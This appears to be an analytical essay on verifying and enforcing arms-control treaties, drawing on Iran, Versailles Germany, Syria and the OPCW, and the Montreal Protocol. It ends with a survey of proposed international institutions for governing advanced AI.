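|---|---|---|---|
| Installed centrifuges | About 19,000 | 6,104 of the oldest model, with 5,060 enriching uranium | 10 years |
| Low-enriched uranium | About 10,000 kg | 300 kg, enriched to no more than 3.67 percent | 15 years |
| Underground plant at Fordow | About 2,700 centrifuges | 1,044 centrifuges, and no uranium enrichment | 15 years |
| Reactor at Arak, which could have made plutonium | Nearly complete | Old reactor vessel removed and its openings filled with concrete | Permanent for that vessel |

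The estimates are easy to reproduce roughly. Engineers measure enrichment in separative work units. Producing one significant quantity of weapons-grade uranium (25 kilograms of U-235) takes about 5,400 units from natural uranium. The permitted stock of 300 kilograms would have saved Iran about 900 of these. If each old centrifuge does 0.9 units a year, 5,060 of them do about 4,550, so

breakout time = (5,400 − 900) ÷ 4,550 ≈ 1 year

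Before the deal, Iran had so much low-enriched uranium that it could have used the best of it and discarded the rest, cutting the enrichment work needed to about 1,300 units. The roughly 10,000 centrifuges then running could have done that in less than two months. On the same assumptions, cutting only the centrifuges would have lengthened breakout time to about three and a half months, and cutting only the uranium to six months, so the deal needed to cut both.

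Iran carried out the physical terms. It eliminated 98 percent of its uranium stockpile and removed more than 13,000 centrifuges, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American research group. The centrifuges were stored under IAEA monitoring rather than destroyed, and Iran could use them to replace broken ones. Inspectors can use a seal on a storeroom door to detect that someone has opened it, but the seal does not keep anyone out.

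Iran could also keep improving its technology. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Iran Deal Analysis* warned that from the eighth year Iran could build and stockpile advanced centrifuges, giving it a "surge capacity" when the first limits expired. At Fordow, 348 centrifuges could keep spinning to make isotopes for other purposes, while 696 stood idle. After 15 years, Iran could enrich uranium there again, as Iran Watch's *Iran Nuclear Deal Timeline* notes. The main exception was the Arak reactor vessel. The deal's technical annex, published by the European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS) as *Annex 1 Nuclear Related Commitments*, required Iran to fill it with enough concrete for the IAEA to verify that nobody could use it again.

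Iran reversed most of the deal's limits, starting in 2019, the year after the United States left. In February 2023, well before inspections collapsed, Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official, told Congress that Iran could produce enough fissile material for one bomb in about 12 days.

The limits in the 2015 nuclear deal were reversible, as its critics said, and Iran accepted them partly for that reason. If Iran had crushed the 13,000 centrifuges it put into storage, it would have had much less bargaining power when the United States withdrew in 2018. Replacing crushed centrifuges would have taken Iran longer than reinstalling stored ones, but it is doubtful that Iran would have agreed to crush them for the sanctions relief on offer.

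### Germany kept its experts

Iran's engineers kept their jobs and their research. After the First World War, the Allies tried much harsher measures in Germany, but they also left the expertise in place.

The Treaty of Versailles of 1919 cut the German army to 100,000 men and banned tanks, submarines and military aircraft. An Allied commission had the right to take delivery of the surplus weapons at places it chose and to supervise their destruction. The German government had to provide any documents the commission thought necessary. These powers are in the State Department's *Inter-Allied Commissions of Control*, an annotated text of the treaty.

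By July 1922 Germany had surrendered 33,484 guns and gun barrels, and 33,410 of them had been destroyed, a British minister told Parliament (Hansard, 1922). The commission also had the means of making guns destroyed, including thousands of gauges, tens of thousands of jigs and entire workshops at the Krupp arsenal, according to an account by a British officer, General Morgan, in *Disarming Germany* (Patea & Waverley Press, 1925). A jig holds a part in position while a machine cuts it, and a factory without jigs cannot make thousands of identical guns.

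German officials and soldiers resisted. Morgan described stones, revolver shots and a bath of hot soup, and at Stettin the police threw two Allied officers down the steps of a barracks they had come to inspect. At a factory in Wittenau, the commission found 113,000 rough castings for rifle barrels, according to a newspaper report in Papers Past, New Zealand's online newspaper archive. The report also mentions a secret system of military training for young people.

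The Allies withdrew the commission on 31 January 1927. Its president, Marshal Ferdinand Foch, announced that Germany had met its obligations. Time's *Momentous Transition* contradicted Foch and explained that the Allies had decided to accept a Germany too weak to threaten France. They were judging the weapons Germany had that year and had no control over how quickly it could make more.

By then German firms and the armed forces had moved some of the banned work abroad, where the commission had no authority. Krupp engineers worked on guns with the Swedish company Bofors. In 1922 German shipbuilders opened an office in The Hague, where they designed submarines for foreign navies. The German army trained pilots at Lipetsk and later tank crews near Kazan, both in the Soviet Union.

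The submarine work shows how much time working abroad could save. In June 1935 Britain agreed that Germany could have submarines again. Eleven days later, Germany commissioned the first one, based on a boat that the Hague office had designed for Finland. Germany had secretly begun building it before the agreement, so foreign work was only part of the reason for the speed. German industry was strong enough to rearm eventually anyway, and it had eight years to prepare without inspectors.

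The Security Council's 1991 ban on supplying Iraq with weapons technology or training only partly guarded against a revival of the country's weapons programmes, because Iraqi scientists kept the knowledge they already had.

### Paying weapons scientists to do other work

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, other governments worried more about the Soviet programme's staff than about its revival. The National Academies, the main scientific advisers to the US government, repeatedly heard an estimate that a mid-level researcher earned about $100 a month. At that wage, scientists might have sold their skills to states such as Iraq, Iran or North Korea.

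In 1992 the United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia agreed to create the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow. A similar centre in Kyiv followed. Scientists proposed civilian research projects, the funding governments chose among them, and the centres paid the scientists from 1994.

The National Research Council's *An Assessment of the International Science and Technology Center* (1996) concluded that the Moscow centre had improved international security by offering useful work to people who might otherwise have designed weapons or sold their expertise. But it also reported that the centre's officials agreed that its grants did not necessarily occupy scientists full-time. A scientist could therefore take a grant and continue weapons work at the same institute.

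Auditors later found that the programmes had trouble identifying the right people. *State Department Oversight of Science Centers Program*, a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, found that the State Department did not know how many senior weapons scientists there were or where they all worked. Russia had also refused the department access to senior scientists at critical institutes under its defence ministry, who presumably had some of the most worrying knowledge.

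The US Energy Department ran a separate programme that paired former weapons scientists with American companies. In December 2007 the GAO examined 97 of its projects, which involved about 6,450 scientists, and found that more than half claimed no weapons experience. Officials at ten Russian and Ukrainian institutes said the money helped them recruit and keep younger scientists. The programme may therefore have helped sustain the institutes whose expertise it was supposed to redirect. The department said the programme had created 2,790 long-term jobs, but it relied on good-faith reports from companies and institutes for that number.

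It is hard to tell whether the grants worked, because no record shows which scientists would have sold secrets without them. The best argument for the programmes is that their cost was small compared with that of a new nuclear state. Their aim was also narrower than that of the Allies in Germany. Russia kept its nuclear weapons and the institutes that designed them, so the grants could at most stop expertise from spreading. Russia left the Moscow centre in 2015, and the centre moved its headquarters to Kazakhstan.

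### Ended or paused

The physical signs are the easiest for inspectors to check, and they matter most for a state that bought its programme abroad. Libya would have found it very hard to replace the centrifuges it shipped out, because it could not make them itself. In a state with its own engineers, such as Germany in 1927 or Iran today, signs involving research, staff and suppliers deserve more weight, because the state can rebuild a factory much faster than it built the first one.

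| What to check | Signs that the programme has ended | Signs that it is only paused |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Witnesses watched the destruction and matched each item with the baseline | Weapons are in storage, or the owner kept the warheads and guidance systems |
| Material | It has left the country or become unusable, and the accounts balance | It sits on site under seal, or part of it is unexplained |
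| Factories | Crews have razed them, or converted them and destroyed the special equipment | The buildings are idle but maintained, with machines still in place |
| Tools and spare parts | Jigs, gauges, moulds and spare machines are gone | Removed machines are in a storeroom, available as replacements |
| Research | It has stopped, or inspectors can see all of it | Engineers are developing better models, or have moved the work abroad |
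| Staff | Inspectors know the key people, who have full-time civilian jobs | Teams are still together under the same managers, or nobody has a complete list |
| Suppliers | Orders for specialised parts have stopped, and exporters confirm it | Front companies are still buying parts |
| Later access | Inspectors can still visit, including sites that the state never listed | Inspections end on a fixed date or cover a single factory |

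## Judging a breach and imposing a penalty

Inspectors who find a restarted factory or an undeclared stock can only report it. Fred Iklé, an American strategist, asked what should happen next in "After Detection—What?", a *Foreign Affairs* article published in January 1961. Roberts, in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question*, calls this the fundamental question about compliance with arms control. Governments were then arguing mainly about how to detect violations, but Iklé wrote that detection is not enough, because the political and military consequences "alone will determine whether or not the violator stands to gain in the end" (quoted in The Foreign Service Journal, 2009).

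A year earlier, Ikle (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, had sorted the possible consequences of a violation. World opinion may turn against the violator, and the injured country may respond politically, rearm to restore the position it would have had without the agreement, or go further. If the injured country only restores that position, the violator has little to fear, because it loses a treaty it was already breaking and keeps any head start it gained while the other side complied.

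### Who decides what

Before a violator suffers any formal consequence, an international body's experts have to establish the facts, for example that some uranium is missing. Governments then have to decide whether those facts amount to a breach and whether to impose a penalty.

| | Technical finding | Political verdict | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | Inspectors and the Director General | Board of Governors, by a simple majority of those voting | The Board can cut off the agency's help. The General Conference can suspend membership rights by two-thirds. |
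| OPCW | The Director-General's staff, who since 2018 can also name the culprit in Syrian attacks | Executive Council, by two-thirds of all 41 members | The conference of all members can suspend treaty rights, by two-thirds of those voting. |
| Security Council | Agencies such as the IAEA, or commissions the Council sets up | The Council, by nine votes and no veto | The Council, by the same vote. Governments then apply the sanctions. |

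This division protects the inspectors, who would find it harder to get into a country if they also set its punishment. But a case can stall each time it passes from one body to another. The IAEA's Board, for example, has treated the timing of its reports to the Security Council as its own choice. It found Iran in breach in September 2005 and reported the breach in February 2006. It found Iran in breach again in June 2025 and took almost 15 months to report that breach.

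### Syria's lost vote

The OPCW took a case against Syria through every stage. OPCW's *Addressing the Possession and Use of Chemical Weapons* (2021) records the sequence, which began with three attacks on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017:

1. A fact-finding mission reported in 2017 and 2018 on the use of chemical weapons there.
2. On 8 April 2020, a separate team of investigators reported "reasonable grounds to believe" that Syria's air force had dropped sarin twice and chlorine once. The chlorine cylinder went through the roof of a hospital.
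3. On 9 July 2020, the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare where it had made and stored these weapons, declare any it still had, and settle the open questions about its original declaration.
4. On 14 October 2020, the Director-General reported that Syria had done none of this.
5. On 21 April 2021, the conference of all members suspended Syria's rights to vote, to stand for election to the Council and to hold office.

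Until November 2017, a joint team of the OPCW and the United Nations was responsible for identifying who had carried out chemical attacks in Syria, and it blamed Syrian forces for several of them. The team's mandate ended after Russia vetoed its renewal in the Security Council. In June 2018 the OPCW's members gave the task to the organisation's own staff, whose work a Security Council veto could not end.

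Eighty-seven states voted for the suspension and 15 against, with 34 abstaining, according to the German broadcaster DW. That was 85 percent of the votes cast for or against. If abstentions had counted, the share would have been 64 percent, just short of the two-thirds required. Many governments did not want to take sides, and the voting rule let them abstain without helping to block the suspension.

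Syria's suspension was a light penalty that still let it attend meetings and submit documents. Members cannot expel a state from the OPCW, as Syria Direct explained at the time, and the Security Council was unlikely to add a further penalty because Russia and China could veto it. Assad's government went on withholding weapons until rebels overthrew it more than three years later. AP (2026) reports that no member had been suspended this way before.

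Lifting the suspension was also difficult. Under the 2021 decision, Syria would regain its rights only once the Director-General reported that it had completed all the measures demanded in 2020. The new government opened sites and archives, but it could not quickly account for records that Assad's officials had hidden or destroyed. In November 2025 the members therefore authorised the Executive Council to restore the rights in view of "any progress made", and said that this set no precedent (OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025)).

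The Council did so by consensus on 9 July 2026, with 19 of the 26 questions about Syria's declaration still open. Abdulghany (2026), in *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights*, points out that the Council approved a destruction plan and inspection agreements for two storage sites on the same day, and that Syria's obligations under the convention never lapsed. The members were right to reward cooperation they could see, because keeping to the original condition would have meant continuing to punish a government for its predecessor's missing records.

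### How large a penalty must be

Suppose that cheating would bring a government a gain worth 10, and that inspectors have an even chance of detecting it. On average, the government would suffer half of any penalty that is certain to follow detection, so the penalty must exceed 20 to deter it. More generally,

penalty > gain ÷ (chance of detection × chance that the penalty follows)

If a veto leaves only a 40 percent chance that anyone imposes the penalty, it must exceed 10 ÷ (0.5 × 0.4), or 50.

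| Chance of detection | Chance that the penalty follows | The penalty must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 20 |
| 50% | 40% | 50 |
| 90% | 40% | 28 |
| 100% | 40% | 25 |
| 50% | 10% | 200 |

Even perfect inspection does not fully make up for an uncertain penalty. If inspectors detect every violation but the council acts on only 40 percent of them, a violator is less likely to be punished, and so less deterred, than if inspectors detect half and the council always acts.

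The calculation assumes that the cheat keeps its gain after being caught, as it would if it had already built the weapon. If it lost the gain when caught, a penalty of just over 10 that was certain to be imposed would be enough. Delay increases the penalty needed. Syria lost its vote four years after the Ltamenah attacks. For a government that discounts each year's wait by 10 percent, a penalty of 50 imposed after four years has the same effect as one of about 33 now, and the delayed penalty would have to exceed 76 to match 50 now.

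The calculation also assumes that an honest government is safe. If it might suffer the same penalty without cheating, only the extra risk from cheating deters it:

penalty > gain ÷ (chance of detection × chance that the penalty follows − chance of suffering it anyway)

If a state has a 10 percent chance of being penalised even when it complies, the penalty needed to deter cheating doubles from 50 to 100. If that chance is 20 percent, it equals the risk of being penalised for cheating, and no penalty deters. Once American officials said that sanctions would outlast his disarmament, Saddam Hussein had some reason to expect punishment even if he complied, as did Iran's leaders after 2018.

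### Reversing the veto

The negotiators of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran tried to make one penalty almost certain. Normally, restoring sanctions that the Security Council has lifted takes a new resolution, which Russia or China could have vetoed. Snapback, in Security Council Resolution 2231, put the opposite question to the vote:

1. A state that takes part in the deal notifies the Council that another is seriously failing to carry it out.
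2. The Council then has 30 days to pass a resolution that keeps the sanctions lifted.
3. If no such resolution passes, the old sanctions return automatically.

A permanent member could therefore use its veto to restore the sanctions but not to block their return, so Britain, France or the United States could each bring them back alone. In the example above, this would raise the chance of a penalty from 40 percent to nearly 100 percent and lower the penalty needed from 50 to 20.

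The United States tried to use the rule in August 2020, two years after it left the deal. Thirteen of the Council's fifteen members objected that a state outside the deal could not invoke the rule, and the attempt failed. Britain, France and Germany, which had stayed in the deal, invoked the rule by notifying the Council on 28 August 2025. On 19 September only four members voted for a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted, so it would have failed even without a veto. The sanctions returned on 27 September. They freeze Iranian assets abroad, prohibit arms deals and penalise work on ballistic missiles, according to AP's *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts* (2026).

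Russia and China do not accept that this happened. They say the notification was invalid and the sanctions ended for good when Resolution 2231 reached its termination date on 18 October 2025. Russia's delegation told the Council in September 2026 that it had finished considering the Iranian nuclear issue, according to Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026).

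Russia and China have had more success in obstructing the monitoring of the sanctions. Snapback revived a committee of Council members and a panel of experts to monitor them. But the Council's members have not agreed on a chair for the committee, and the two governments rejected all eight experts whom the UN Secretariat proposed in April 2026, according to The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (2026). On 17 September they vetoed an extension of the panel's mandate that 11 members supported. Russia had ended expert monitoring of sanctions on North Korea in the same way in March 2024.

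The drafters in 2015 ensured that a veto could not block the return of sanctions, but a veto could still end the experts' mandate, which had to be renewed each year by an ordinary vote. A mandate that continued until the Council voted to end it would have closed this gap. Snapback also works only once. After September 2025 the Europeans had no further UN sanctions to threaten Iran with, and Iran had lost the sanctions relief that gave it a reason to bargain.

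### Iran and the inspectors, 2018 to 2026

In May 2018 President Trump took the United States out of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran and began to restore American sanctions, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping within the deal's limits. Iran thus suffered a heavy penalty without any finding against it. A year later it began to exceed the limits, and in February 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol. In June 2022, when the IAEA's Board criticised Iran for failing to explain uranium traces at undeclared sites, Iran removed 27 of the agency's cameras.

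Those traces led to the breach finding that the Board adopted on 12 June 2025, by 19 votes to 3 with 11 abstentions. Iran announced a new enrichment plant at Isfahan the same day, and inspectors were due to visit it on 13 June, according to Libnanews' *Iran* (2026). That day Israel started bombing Iran's nuclear sites, and the United States joined in on 22 June. After twelve days of war, Iran's parliament passed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA. Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026) reports that Iran cited safety and the agency's failure to condemn the attacks as its reasons.

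Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on 9 September 2025 on how inspections might resume. When the UN sanctions returned later that month, Iran treated the agreement as no longer relevant. It occasionally let inspectors into undamaged sites but kept them out of the bombed ones.

The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026 and killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran blocked the Strait of Hormuz, through which about a fifth of the world's oil and liquefied natural gas had passed. In June, Trump and Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed a 14-point memorandum. The two sides promised to end the fighting and reach a final deal within 60 days. They left the details of the nuclear question to that deal, according to The Indian Express' *The Iran-US MoU ends today* (2026). Iran was to dilute its enriched uranium, and the United States waived some sanctions.

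The two governments disagreed about inspection within a week. Iran's foreign ministry said no visits to the bombed sites were planned. The IAEA's Director General, Rafael Grossi, replied that the memorandum assigned his agency to supervise the work on nuclear material, so its staff would have to inspect. "This is going to happen", he said, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear agency boss says inspectors will visit Iran's nuclear sites* (2026).

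Iran accused the United States of breaking the memorandum by opening a shipping lane through the strait outside Iranian control, and it attacked ships that used the lane. The United States resumed bombing, as The American Conservative's *U.S.–Iran MOU Deadline Expires* reports. The 60-day deadline passed on 17 August without a deal. By then Washington had withdrawn its waivers on Iranian oil and reimposed a naval blockade, according to Boxerman's *US and Iran blow through deadline to agree to a broad deal*.

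On 9 September 2026 the IAEA's Board voted by 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. Russia, China and Niger voted against. The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* reports that the vote built on the June 2025 finding and a June 2026 resolution that had told Iran to declare its remaining enriched uranium and let inspectors check it.

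The referral combined an old complaint, that Iran had not explained nuclear material at places it had never declared, with a new one, that inspectors could not tell what had happened to the material it had declared. The new complaint does not show that Iran diverted anything, but refusing access is itself a breach because a state under safeguards must let the agency check.

In 2006 a report from the Board led the Security Council to order Iran to suspend enrichment and then to impose several rounds of sanctions. In 2026 Russia and China joined Iran in declaring that the Board had no legal basis for the referral, and the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) judged that the Council was unlikely to act. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, a research organisation, called the resolution "an exercise in futility" in AFP's *IAEA board refers Iran to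 UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026). That may be too harsh, since the European Union backed the resolution and governments can use it to justify their own sanctions. But the UN sanctions had already returned a year earlier, so the Council had few new penalties to impose, even without a veto.

Between February and November, the IAEA carried out on-site checks in Iran only at the Bushehr power station, according to a joint statement by the United States, Britain, France and Germany (Israel National News, 2026). In a report of 13 November, the IAEA concluded that it could not rule out the diversion of declared material. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reported that the agency also proposed "incremental steps" towards the inspectors' return. Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026) reports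 that the four governments accused Iran of "stonewalling" on 19 November.

Iran, Russia and China had replied the day before that inspections could fully resume only after the attacks and threats ended and Iran had credible guarantees against new ones. On 29 November the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation said the IAEA must also condemn the bombing first, according to *Iran’s Nuclear Standoff* in the newsletter Savage Minds.

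### What bombing did to verification

Just before the strikes of June 2025, the IAEA put Iran's stock of uranium enriched to up to 60 percent at 440.9 kilograms, containing about 265 kilograms of U-235, or ten significant quantities. Since then the agency has only been able to estimate that more than 200 kilograms remain at one site. It does not know exactly where the new Isfahan plant is or whether it contains nuclear material.

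The bombing reduced what Iran could make by destroying or badly damaging the three enrichment plants at the centre of its programme. In June 2026 ABC News reported that both Iran and the IAEA said enrichment had stopped. But most of the work of making bomb material is in the early stages. Producing one significant quantity of weapons-grade uranium takes about 5,400 separative work units from natural uranium, compared with about 100 from 42 kilograms of uranium already enriched to 60 percent. About 170 of Iran's oldest centrifuges could do the latter in about eight months, in a hall much smaller than the bombed plants. The missing stock, which inspectors can no longer see, therefore matters more than the lost machines.

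Former officials expect a "heavy slog" if inspectors return, Furlong reports in *Veterans Of Iran Talks*. If inspectors recovered 90 percent of the stock from tunnels and rubble, the missing 44 kilograms would contain about 26 kilograms of U-235, slightly more than one significant quantity. Iran could say that the explosions had scattered the missing material, and the agency might be unable to disprove this.

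Israel had used force against a safeguarded site before. On 7 June 1981 its aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad that had not yet started up. The Security Council unanimously condemned the attack in Resolution 487 but imposed no penalty. Iran's mission in Vienna claims, citing declassified American documents, that the United States threatened the IAEA's budget to stop the agency from fully suspending Israel.

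Iraq remained in the NPT after the 1981 attack and kept admitting inspectors to its declared sites. It also began a larger, secret programme to enrich uranium, which the IAEA did not discover until after the 1991 war. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who interviewed Iraqi scientists, argues that the attack turned a hesitant interest in the bomb into a determined effort. Defenders of the strike reply that it closed the plutonium route and that Iraq still had no bomb ten years later. Both claims can be true, but the reactor would have been harder to use secretly for a bomb than the sites Iraq used later, because French technicians would have worked there and inspectors would have visited.

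Iran had a large stock of bomb material in 2025, whereas Iraq had very little in 1981. Iraq also let inspectors keep their routine access, which falsely reassured other governments, while Iran's refusal of access is at least obvious.

The bombing has also strengthened Iran's argument that inspection is dangerous. Both wars began a day after the IAEA had acted, as Mint's *Iran Nuclear Impasse Deepens After US Wins UN Watchdog Vote* notes. The first followed the breach finding, and the second followed a report of renewed activity near the bombed sites. Iran's mission complained in November 2026 that it had no assurance that inspectors' findings would not be used to choose future targets. The Jewish Press editorial *Debunking Iran’s Most Recent Nuclear Inspection Stonewall* (2026) responds that transparency is the surest protection against attack. That is hard to reconcile with Israel's strikes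 in June 2025 on declared plants that inspectors were still visiting.

The Western governments have the better legal argument. Iran's safeguards agreement has no clause that lets it suspend inspections on its own, and Grossi has said that no technical obstacle prevents a visit. But the agency has no troops, so in practice it needs Iran's consent. The transparency–security trade-off is acute here because Iran would have to reveal the surviving part of its programme to inspectors who report to a Board on which the United States sits, while American officials threaten new strikes. Iran may also have worse motives, such as keeping its stock as a bargaining counter or for a bomb. Outsiders cannot tell these motives apart while the sites stay closed.

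### Shutting non-members out of trade

Sanctions and bombing both require governments to decide on a penalty after a breach. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, under which states phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, included a penalty from the start. Members had to ban imports of the listed chemicals from non-members from 1990 and exports to them from 1993. They also agreed to restrict imports of products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators. A non-member could avoid the bans by showing that it was meeting the treaty's limits.

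The ban became more costly to non-members as the treaty grew. Suppose that staying out saves a country 10 but loses it 0.5 in trade with each member. With ten members, it is still better off outside by 5. With more than 20, it gains by joining, and its joining increases the loss for countries still outside. South Korea, which exported refrigerators and cars, joined in 1992, and trade seems to have been a large part of the reason. In 1990 members also set up a fund to pay for new equipment in poorer countries, and China and India joined afterwards. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had joined.

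Members of the Montreal Protocol have mostly treated breaches leniently. In 1995 Russia warned that it would miss the deadline for ending production of ozone-depleting chemicals. The other members agreed a timetable with it and limited its exports of the chemicals. Foreign donors helped pay to close the plants, which stopped production in 2000. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, were rising again. Monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan helped trace much of the increase to eastern China. China acted against illegal factories, and the emissions fell within about two years without any formal penalty.

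Weapons treaties have copied the trade ban in a limited way. Since 2000, members of the Chemical Weapons Convention may not trade certain weapon ingredients with non-members. But exclusion from trade works best against a state whose industry needs foreign customers or parts, and a government set on a weapon may accept the lost trade. Exclusion also depends on the main suppliers taking part. If Russia and China keep trading with Iran because they regard the UN sanctions as void, the sanctions lose much of their effect even though no treaty or resolution has changed.

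### Leaving the treaty

A state can also try to avoid a penalty by withdrawing. Article X of the NPT lets a member leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its "supreme interests". It must explain those events to the other members and the Security Council, but nobody has to accept the explanation. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires 90 days' notice on similar grounds, and the INF Treaty required six months. A member of the Montreal Protocol may leave on a year's notice once it has been bound by the limits for four years.

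Fewer states would join treaties that had no withdrawal clause. Such a clause also gives the injured side a lawful response to cheating. The United States used one when it left the INF Treaty in 2019 over Russia's missile. In Iklé's terms, it was restoring the position it would have had without the agreement. But a state can also use its membership to acquire plants and training, then leave when it is ready, as North Korea did when it withdrew from the NPT in 2003.

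The NPT's three-month notice period for withdrawal gives less protection against a state with a short breakout time, meaning the time it needs to produce enough material for a bomb. Iran's breakout time was about a year under the 2015 deal but less than two weeks by 2023. A state that close to a bomb could give notice and have the material before the three months were over, although diverting it during that period would still break the treaty.

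Governments have tried to reduce what a state gains by withdrawing from a treaty without removing its right to withdraw. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state that withdraws remains responsible for breaches it committed as a member. In Resolution 1887 (2009), the Security Council repeated this for the NPT and encouraged suppliers to require that a state leaving the treaty return the material and equipment it received. Suppliers can also insist on safeguards that continue after withdrawal. These measures mostly affect imported plants, so they would do little about centrifuges that Iran built itself.

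### Punishment or management

Abram Chayes, the State Department's legal adviser under President Kennedy, and Antonia Handler Chayes argued in *On Compliance* (1993) and *The New Sovereignty* (1995) that treaty bodies rely too much on the idea of punishment. In their view, most states mean to keep the treaties they sign. When states fail to do so, the usual causes are unclear wording, a lack of money or skilled staff, and the time it takes to change an industry. Sanctions are costly, they come late, and states apply them unevenly. The Chayeses preferred to manage breaches through regular reporting, technical help, dispute settlement and persistent questioning in front of other members.

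George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in 1996 in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* They accepted that states mostly comply and seldom face punishment, but they thought this was because most treaties are shallow, meaning they ask governments to do little more than they would have done anyway. A deep agreement requires governments to change their behaviour a lot, which gives each member more to gain by cheating. It therefore needs a larger threatened penalty, and states that cannot arrange one tend to settle for shallow commitments.

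Suppose the cost of a cut required by a treaty rises with the square of its size, so that a cut of 1 costs a government 1 and a cut of 3 costs it 9. If cheating carries a 20 percent chance of a penalty, the penalty must exceed 5 to deter cheating on the shallower treaty and 45 to deter it on the deeper one. Good compliance with the shallower treaty would give no information about whether states would keep the deeper one.

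This reply is partly persuasive for treaties that end weapons programmes, because they are deep almost by definition. A government that gives up a nearly finished bomb has far more to gain by cheating than one that files its chemical statistics late. Counting breaches is also misleading, because late filings are numerous and a single hidden bomb matters more than all of them. The Biological Weapons Convention had the weakest enforcement of the weapons treaties, and the Soviet Union's violation of it was the largest violation of any of these treaties.

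The Montreal Protocol is harder to count as evidence for either side. Its members accepted deep cuts and managed most breaches with money and patience, as the Chayeses would expect. But they had joined under a ban on trade with non-members, as Downs and his colleagues would expect, and substitutes for the banned chemicals were becoming cheaper. Russia's delay was the kind of breach the Chayeses had in mind, because the government admitted it in advance and lacked the money to comply on time.

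Both approaches failed in Assad's Syria. The OPCW questioned Syrian officials for years but settled only a few of the open issues, and taking away Syria's vote changed nothing. Downs and his colleagues could argue that the penalty was too small, but Iran faced much larger penalties, including two wars, and ended up under less inspection than before. The argument for enforcement assumes that penalties fall only on states that cheat, and that the institution can still check whether the cheating has stopped, but neither was true for Iran after 2018.

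The choice between helping and penalising a state depends on whether it is unable or unwilling to comply, and inspectors often can't tell at first. The OPCW's procedure can help them find out, because the Executive Council must ask the state to correct the problem by a deadline before members suspend its rights. A government that has made a mistake can usually show progress by then, as South Africa did with its uranium accounts when the IAEA asked for records. If a government has opened no sites by the deadline, others have a reason to stop offering help, though they must still find a penalty that Russia, China or another patron will not undo.

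## Proposed institutions for AI

The United States and China build most of the world's advanced AI, and either can veto a penalty in the UN Security Council. An institution that limits AI development therefore needs both governments to accept limits, which the United States and the Soviet Union failed to do for the atomic bomb in 1946. Other governments have far less to bargain with. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) puts the United States' share of the world's AI compute (the computing power that trains and runs AI) at about 75 percent, China's at 15 percent and the European Union's at about 5 percent.

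Researchers have proposed three main kinds of institution: a joint laboratory, a body that certifies each state's rules, and a body that halts development. Some worry mainly about misuse, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Others worry more about losing control of superintelligence, AI that would be much better than people at all mental tasks. Superintelligence does not exist yet, but several leading companies are trying to build it.

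### A joint laboratory

The phrase "CERN for AI" covers very different plans. Some would add a publicly funded laboratory to existing national and company projects, while others would replace those projects.

The most exclusive plan is the Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, which Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed in 2023. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can match people across the full range of mental work. Member states would fund the consortium, share its benefits and ban all other development of advanced AI. It would be both a joint project and a prohibition body, like the authority in the 1946 plan for atomic energy. Companies could still build systems for particular tasks. Hausenloy and colleagues did not try to explain how governments would agree to the ban.

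*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho and colleagues, 2023) describes a milder version, an AI Safety Project modelled on CERN and the ITER fusion reactor. The project would give leading researchers a large amount of compute and access to companies' most advanced models, but only for safety research, and it would not forbid anything. Ho and colleagues warned that it might draw safety researchers away from the companies, and that companies might be unwilling to share their models.

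The European Union's proposal would speed up AI development in Europe. In February 2025 the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, compared a new investment plan to CERN. The plan included a €20 billion fund for AI "gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced chips, where companies and scientists could train large models.

Voting rules matter more in a laboratory that replaces other projects, because its members would have none of their own to fall back on. Rose Hadshar and Will MacAskill of the research organisation Forethought suggested in 2025 that an AGI project could learn from Intelsat, which the United States and other countries set up in 1964 to run communications satellites. Members' votes depended on their investment, and the American company Comsat began with about 61 percent of the votes. The permanent agreement of 1973 limited each member to 40 percent. Members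 had to consult Intelsat before setting up a separate international system, but Intelsat could not forbid it, and in 1984 the United States decided to allow private competitors.

An international laboratory without the United States or China could hardly replace national programmes. By The Korea Times' figures, all other countries together have about 10 percent of the world's AI compute. Even if they pooled all of it, they would have two-thirds as much as China and less than a seventh as much as the United States. Smaller plans are more realistic. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a proposal by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr for countries such as India, Japan and Brazil to share testing facilities and strengthen safety research institutes.

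### Certifying states' rules

In a *Foreign Affairs* article published on 3 December, Trager (2026), who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, proposed an international body that would have no inspectors. It would set safety standards, check whether each state had written them into its own rules, and certify the states that had. Its members would trade AI technology only with certified states. The standards might ban models that pose serious biological risks and require outside experts to evaluate the most advanced models. They might also allow AI systems to develop their successors only under close supervision and with a way to stop the process.

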